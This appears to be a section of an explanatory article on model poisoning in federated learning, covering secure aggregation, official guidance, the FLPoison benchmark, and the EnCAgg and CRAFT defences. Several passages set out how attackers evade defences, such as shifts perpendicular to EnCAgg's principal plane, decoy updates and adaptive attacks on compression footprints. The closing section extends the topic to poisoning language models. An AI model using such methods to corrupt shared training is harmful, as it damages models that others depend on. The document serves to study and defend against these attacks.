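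The server needs to know an update's length to clip it, and needs the update itself to run Krum or the median. **Secure aggregation**, a cryptographic protocol, hides both to protect privacy, since an individual update can reveal information about the data behind it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the protocol reveals only the new global model, and Google has deployed efficient versions.

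In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the updates 1.0, 1.2 and −19. The first and second agree on 40, the first and third on −7, and the second and third on 15.

| Client | Update | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 + 40 − 7 | 34.0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.2 − 40 + 15 | −23.8 |
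| Third | −19 | −19 + 7 − 15 | −27.0 |

The random numbers cancel, so the three messages have the same sum as the updates, −16.8. The server can compute the mean, but it can't tell which client's update was −19. The first client's message is the largest in magnitude, although its update is honest.

The server can still check the total and discard a round whose result is absurd. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, it would discard about a tenth of the rounds when 100 clients are drawn per round, and nearly all of them when 5,000 are drawn. The check would miss a malicious update of ordinary length, because such an update would barely change the total. Asking clients to clip their own updates doesn't help either, because a model poisoner can skip that step.

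Chandran, Önen and Schneider describe the resulting dilemma, in which a federation needs secure aggregation to protect its clients' privacy but also needs clustering or filtering to protect its model from poisoning. One way to get both, used by EIFFeL, is for each client to prove that its update passes a check, such as a length limit, without revealing the update. In *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government blog post written with NIST, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit reported that researchers were adapting existing defences to private training, but that most of this work had not yet reached practical software libraries. It expected this to change within a few years.

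The same post says that a UK and US government competition for privacy-preserving systems avoided the problem by giving participants clean IID data and not requiring their systems to withstand malicious clients. Two of the winners, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong, say that the limited information available in such systems makes it hard to tell an attack from a poor update.

The most practical conclusion of *Back to the Drawing Board* is that norm clipping is effective and takes little computation when the share of compromised clients is realistic. This conclusion is weaker for deployed systems that use secure aggregation, because the server needs additional cryptography to clip reliably. Without that cryptography, the results for the plain mean apply instead.

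### Official guidance

NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues that attacks on a federated model's overall accuracy usually require a large share of the clients, but it is less optimistic about defences. A motivated attacker can get past robust aggregation rules by designing updates around them, and clipping and differential privacy offer only partial protection. These two defences also usually lower accuracy, though the CIFAR-10 result above is an exception, at least for a well-chosen clipping limit.

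European guidance puts more emphasis on detection. EDPS and AEPD (2025), the data protection authorities for the EU's institutions and for Spain, recommend analysing the updates from client devices for statistical anomalies. The most promising approach, in their view, is to identify and remove poisoned models before they affect the global one. They also warn that phones are hard to protect because their owners lack the expertise and resources of an organisation. The recommended analysis is straightforward when the server can inspect each update, but secure aggregation is meant to prevent such inspection.

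In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), Britain's Information Commissioner's Office tells organisations to assess the risk of an attacker "manipulating the model". Its other advice is mostly about privacy. If the assessment finds that personal information could be exposed, the Office recommends combining federated learning with other privacy technologies. Organisations that do this should check that the server can still limit malicious updates.

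### Recorded incidents

NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, none of which involved federated learning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal's malware classifier would mislabel it.

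In all three cases, the attackers supplied bad data to a central system that kept learning after release. They needed no access to anyone's training software, so these incidents resemble data poisoning more than attacks in which a client writes its own update. NIST notes that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

NIST's list includes no federated case, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since NIST gives examples and doesn't claim the list is complete. The attacks it includes were also easy to notice. Tay's posts were public, and the Gmail campaigns involved millions of messages. An attack that made a keyboard's suggestions useless would probably attract attention too, but if an attack lowered a model's accuracy by 3 points, the operator could attribute the loss to the normal limits of the data. With secure aggregation,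 the operator couldn't examine the individual updates afterwards.

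## Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences: a common test

Most accuracy figures for these attacks come from researchers who tested their own attack or defence, with clients, data and settings they chose. That is how PoisonedFL could lower a model's accuracy by 85 points under FLTrust in one paper and by 7 in another. In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues released FLPoison, a benchmark that runs 15 attacks against 17 defences in shared code. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, and the other seven are backdoors and similar targeted attacks.

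The test used LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST digits and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs. It paired each attack with each defence on both datasets, under two training algorithms and with both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings. Under FedSGD, clients reported after every training step, for 500 rounds on MNIST and 800 on CIFAR-10. Under FedOpt, they trained for five local epochs between reports, for 500 rounds. The non-IID split used a Dirichlet concentration parameter of 0.5.

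All clients took part in every round. Some runs apparently had 24 malicious clients among 50 (48%) and others 4 among 20 (20%), so differences between datasets or algorithms may partly reflect the different shares of malicious clients. Both shares are far above what a large production system is likely to face.

### Accuracy under the eight untargeted attacks

The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over the defences, both algorithms and both data splits.

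| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang and colleagues (version for Krum) | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

On MNIST, all the attacks except mimic ended within about 10 points of one another. Inner product manipulation, Min-Sum and *A Little Is Enough* did the most harm, but sign flipping came within 0.3 points of third place, so the ranking means little. The attacks differed more clearly on CIFAR-10, where noise, sign flipping and the attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 17 to 21 points, *A Little Is Enough* by about 1 and the rest by about 6.

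Surprisingly, two attacks from the earliest papers, each a single line of arithmetic, beat attacks designed to improve on them. This is partly because the ranking averages accuracy across defences. Suppose a crude attack reduces the model to 10% accuracy under half the defences and leaves it at 70% under the others, while a subtle attack lowers accuracy by 10 points under all of them. The crude attack ranks first because the model's average accuracy is 40% under it and 60% under the subtle one. But if an operator's defence stops the crude attack, only the subtle one is a threat. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that noise and reversals cause large disturbances under defences that look for outliers without a robust statistic or a reliable reference.

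The share of malicious clients also favours sign flipping. If 24 of 50 clients reverse their updates without enlarging them, the mean keeps only (26 − 24)/50, or 4%, of the honest step. If 4 of 20 clients do so, it keeps 60%. In a separate MNIST test with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by a further 35% under sign flipping, 31% under Fang and colleagues' attack and 15% under noise (presumably percentage points).

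The subtle attacks may also have been run at weak settings. For *A Little Is Enough*, Zhang and colleagues calculated the size of the shift with the bell-curve formula, which gives 1.43 standard deviations for 24 malicious clients among 50 but only 0.16 for 4 among 20. They blame small values for the attack's failure on CIFAR-10 and conclude that the shift has to be tuned by hand, as it was by Baruch and colleagues.

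### How the data and the algorithm change the ranking

The averages hide a reversal. The next table splits the MNIST results by setting and gives attack impact in percentage points.

| Attack | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 38.9 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 14.5 |
| Sign flipping | 45.4 | 51.4 | 17.1 | 34.8 |
| A Little Is Enough | 8.2 | 62.1 | 45.4 | 34.6 |
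| Inner product manipulation | 29.6 | 51.6 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | 29.3 | 47.8 | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Min-Max | 9.7 | 66.1 | 7.1 | 56.2 |
| Min-Sum | 9.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 66.9 |
| Mimic | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Min-Max and Min-Sum did little damage on IID data but were the two most damaging attacks on non-IID data. When clients hold different digits, honest updates lie further apart, so both attacks can push malicious updates further. The Noise attack did less harm on non-IID data than on IID data under both algorithms.

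On CIFAR-10, the distance-based attacks stayed weak even on non-IID data. Under FedSGD on that data, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 13 points, while Fang and colleagues' attack lowered it by 34, to 29.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute that attack's strong results on both IID and non-IID data to the way it combines a harmful direction with a step sized to pass Krum.

Most attacks did less harm under FedOpt than under FedSGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that updates are more stable after several passes through the data, which makes manipulated updates easier to detect. The exception on MNIST was *A Little Is Enough*, whose impact on IID data rose from 8 points under FedSGD to 45 under FedOpt. A difference in the share of malicious clients could explain some of these gaps.

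### Which defences held

Here is the average accuracy for 13 of the defences and the plain mean. The FedSGD columns show the harder case of non-IID data.

| Rule | MNIST, all settings | MNIST, FedSGD non-IID | CIFAR-10, all settings | CIFAR-10, FedSGD non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 88.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 52.3% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 61.8% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
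| FLAME | 76.6% | 55.0% | 67.4% | 51.7% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 54.7% | 65.6% | 44.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 54.3% |
| Mean | 62.4% | 47.0% | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 45.3% | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 39.8% | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 45.5% | 60.2% | 43.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 46.0% | 64.6% | 46.0% |
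| Bulyan | 56.4% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 43.3% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 26.4% | 41.1% | 24.2% |

(The averages for attacks and for defences agree best if the defence figures also count the runs without an attack. If so, they slightly overstate how well every rule withstood attacks.)

Zhang and colleagues rank the median, FLTrust, DnC and FLAME as the best defences across settings. On non-IID data, only FLTrust deserves this ranking. It averaged about 80% over both datasets, while the next best, DnC and norm clipping, averaged only about 66%. However, FLTrust's server had clean examples from the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage that few operators would have.

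Six defences did worse on MNIST than no defence at all, largely because of the high share of malicious clients. With 24 malicious clients among 50, Krum is just outside the conditions for its guarantee, and Bulyan would need at least 99 clients. Bucketing is in an even worse position because almost three quarters of random pairs drawn from those 50 clients contain a malicious one. These results show how the rules perform outside the conditions their designers set, and are less informative about a federation with 5% malicious clients.

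When the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, about 20% with FLAME, and only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

The defences' running times varied widely. On MNIST, the median, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain mean, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, a backdoor defence that tests each client's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long. FoolsGold couldn't run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't suit the task.

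### What an average leaves out

An attacker can try several attacks in simulation and use the one that works, so an operator should care most about a defence's worst result, which an average doesn't show.

The benchmark also has no attacks built against the defences that did best. Fang and colleagues' attack is tailored to Krum. DnC's 83.3% on MNIST is an average over attacks that were not designed to evade it, whereas Choudhary and colleagues used a decoy to get malicious updates past DnC, and STRIKE brought it down to 17.6% on handwritten characters. The untargeted attacks in FLPoison all date from 2021 or earlier. They do not include PoisonedFL or other attacks that keep pushing in one direction, so the rankings don't show whether a defence that withstands attacks in individual rounds also withstands hundreds of small, consistent shifts.

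The models are small, and the larger one, ResNet-18, wasn't especially well trained. It reached about 75% accuracy on IID photographs without an attack, compared with 82% in a 2026 test of another defence. Every client also takes part in every round, so FLPoison can't show how much selecting only some of them would help against untargeted attacks. *BackFed* (2025), a similar benchmark for backdoors, recommends a low server learning rate and selecting only a few clients per round from a large pool. It also shares FLPoison's most general finding, that several popular attacks and defences perform worse in a common test than earlier reports had claimed.

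### Clustering around clients known to be honest

Papers that propose new defences still use their own tests. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a defence for federations in which the number of active attackers changes from round to round and may exceed the number of honest clients. No rule that trusts the majority can work when attackers outnumber honest clients. EnCAgg needs at least two clients that the server knows to be honest, and uses them as reference points.

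1. The server finds the two directions along which the clients' updates vary most (the first two principal components) and plots each update as a point in that plane.
2. It takes a fairly short distance between two known honest clients as a radius $\varepsilon$, and groups points that have enough neighbours within that radius.
3. It keeps the group that contains the known honest clients, or the group nearest to them, and drops any member further than $3\varepsilon$ from every known honest client. Isolated points stay in for a second look.
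4. A small neural network places artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server groups everything again, so that isolated honest updates can join through these bridges.
5. It discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest group.

Tianyun Zhang and colleagues tested this with 20 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Malicious clients chose in each round whether to attack, so the stated share of attackers is a maximum. FLGuardian, a recent competing defence, groups updates layer by layer. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the plain mean reached 82.0% without an attack.

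| Rule | Little Is Enough, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | Little Is Enough, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| FLTrust | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

With 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg beats FLGuardian by less than a percentage point. The gap at 60% is very large, but most of the rival defences assume an honest majority, so they could not have worked there. FLTrust is the fair comparison because it also relies on something the server trusts. It failed in this test, although it ranked first in FLPoison.

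EnCAgg's weak point is the plane. A model has millions of weights, and the server looks at two directions. Tianyun Zhang and colleagues built an attack on this weakness that starts from an honest update and adds a change perpendicular to the plane:

$$g_{\text{mal}} = g_{\text{ref}} + \delta_{\parallel} + \delta_{\perp}, \qquad V^\top \delta_{\perp} \approx 0.$$

The columns of $V$ are the plane's two directions. The small change $\delta_{\parallel}$ keeps the point close to the honest group, and $\delta_{\perp}$ harms the model. EnCAgg kept 97.5% accuracy when 10% of clients were malicious and 94.7% when 60% were. At 60%, the other rules fell to between 70% and 76%.

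The attack is mild, though. Even the plain mean kept 73.1% accuracy when 60% of the clients were malicious, and the attackers could have reduced it to guessing with one enormous update. The attack has to stay mild because a large shared change would become one of the two main directions of variation, and the server would detect it. Decoys might remove that limit. If two malicious clients sent extreme updates in two unrelated directions, those could define the plane, and the other malicious clients could then shift their updates much further perpendicular to it. The same trick worked against DnC, but the tests of EnCAgg don't include it.

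The server must know some honest clients, which is easier to arrange with hospitals under contract than with phones. These landmark clients must also stay honest, because an attacker who takes one over can move the honest group.

### Compression as a fingerprint

In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) use the compression that many systems already need to save bandwidth. When clients compress their updates, some detail is lost, and how much depends on the pattern of numbers in the update. They argue that a manufactured update has a different pattern from one produced by training.

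Their defence, CRAFT, decompresses the updates and rescales each weight by the clients' median and typical deviation. The server then compresses and decompresses every update once more and records five numbers, the **compression footprint**:

- the size of the error relative to the update
- the cosine similarity between the update before and after
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of entries close to zero
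- the compression ratio

The server does this itself because a malicious client could lie about its footprint. It then looks for the client whose footprint has a majority of all the clients within the smallest radius $r$, and gives client $i$, at distance $D_i$ from that centre, the trust score

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + (2D_i/r)^4}.$$

A client at the centre gets a score of 1. The score falls to 0.5 halfway to the edge, 0.06 at the edge and less than 0.001 at three times the radius. The new global update is the weighted median of the clients' updates for each model parameter, with these scores as the weights.

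The attack in *A Little Is Enough* shows why this can work. Its update lies a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean in every weight, so after rescaling its entries are all close to the same number, whereas the entries of an honest update are scattered around zero. The two updates may be equally far from the other clients' updates, but they compress very differently. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the share of near-zero entries accounted for 68% of the separation under this attack. Under inner product manipulation, the mean squared error contributed most.

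Shome and Eiers used 25 clients, 9 of them malicious (36%), and IID data. They tested four familiar attacks, PoisonedFL, and Sine. Sine keeps malicious updates aligned with honest ones to get past tests of an update's direction. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy over the six attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Median | 10.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
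| Trimmed mean | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Bulyan | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| DnC | 51.3% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| CRAFT | 54.1% | 82.9% | 81.1% |

For every classical rule, at least one attack made the model useless or nearly so on CIFAR-10 and Purchase. DnC and CRAFT performed about equally well. Each beat the other in 9 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, mostly by a few points. With CRAFT, the server doesn't have to supply the number of malicious clients, which DnC requires, but each round takes longer, with 1.35 seconds of server time instead of 0.40 on CIFAR-10.

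CRAFT is meant for IID or mildly non-IID data because under its trust scores an honest client with an unusual footprint loses its influence just as an attacker does. When Shome and Eiers divided CIFAR-10 more unevenly, lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 1.0 to 0.3, the malicious clients' share of the total weight under Min-Max rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of the clients. Even when attackers have little weight, the model may perform poorly if clients with rare data have lost their weight too.

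In another test, the attacker adapted by running the whole defence on its own computer and choosing the multiple of its inner product attack that shifted the final result most. Over 50 rounds, this made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Purchase but lowered accuracy noticeably more on Fashion-MNIST. However, the attacker could change only the length of its update. An attacker that knew about footprints would more likely change the update's texture, for instance by adding noise from its clients' own honest training to the malicious shift, but this has not been tested.

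### One name, several attacks

These three sets of tests all include *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10, but their results differ widely. In FLPoison, the attack lowered accuracy by about one point on average. With 36% malicious clients and a shift of one standard deviation, Shome and Eiers found that accuracy fell to 23.7% under Krum but was 52.3% under the plain mean. In the EnCAgg tests, accuracy under the plain mean fell by 45 points with at most two malicious clients among 20.

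That last result can't come from the attack as Baruch and colleagues defined it, because their formula gives a shift of zero for 2 malicious clients among 20. Tianyun Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a small push against the honest mean, which is closer to inner product manipulation. The push they used was evidently not small.

Inner product manipulation has the same problem. Shome and Eiers set its multiple to 10, so each malicious client sends the honest mean multiplied by −10. With 9 such clients among 25, the plain mean is (16 − 90)/25, about −3 times the honest update, and the model collapses. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta found that Krum withstands manipulations of that size but not small ones. CRAFT's good result under this attack therefore concerns a scaled reversal more than the subtle manipulation for which the attack is known.

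In Shome and Eiers's test, PoisonedFL reduced the accuracy of the plain mean and the trimmed mean to the level of guessing, as its designers had reported. Krum kept 57.4% accuracy, whereas Multi-Krum had 10% in the designers' own test. Neither result refutes the other, because Krum and Multi-Krum are different rules and the federations differed in size. Claims that a defence "withstands" a named attack can therefore be compared only if they give at least the size of the push, the number of malicious clients and the data split.

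### From image classifiers to language models

None of these three tests involved training a language model. The closest is EnCAgg's third task, MIND, in which 50 clients train a recommender on news articles. The recommender uses attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, but it ranks articles and doesn't write text. Its performance is the chance that it ranks an article the user clicked above one the user ignored, so random guessing scores 50%.

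The plain mean scored 65.2% without an attack. Under *A Little Is Enough* with 10% malicious clients, it fell to 51.5% and Krum to 51.8%, while FLTrust scored 60.2% and EnCAgg 65.1%. With 60% malicious clients, every rule except EnCAgg scored between 46% and 54% under all three attacks. Small manipulations can badly degrade an attention-based model, as they do an image classifier, at least at the strengths tested.

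FLPoison's rankings, obtained on digits and small photographs, may not hold for federated fine-tuning of language models. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, and it often trains only a small set of added weights. Fewer weights give an attacker fewer places to hide small shifts, but a few damaged ones may affect everything the model writes. *FedSecurity* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) extended a benchmark of attacks and defences to federated language models, so these effects can be tested directly.
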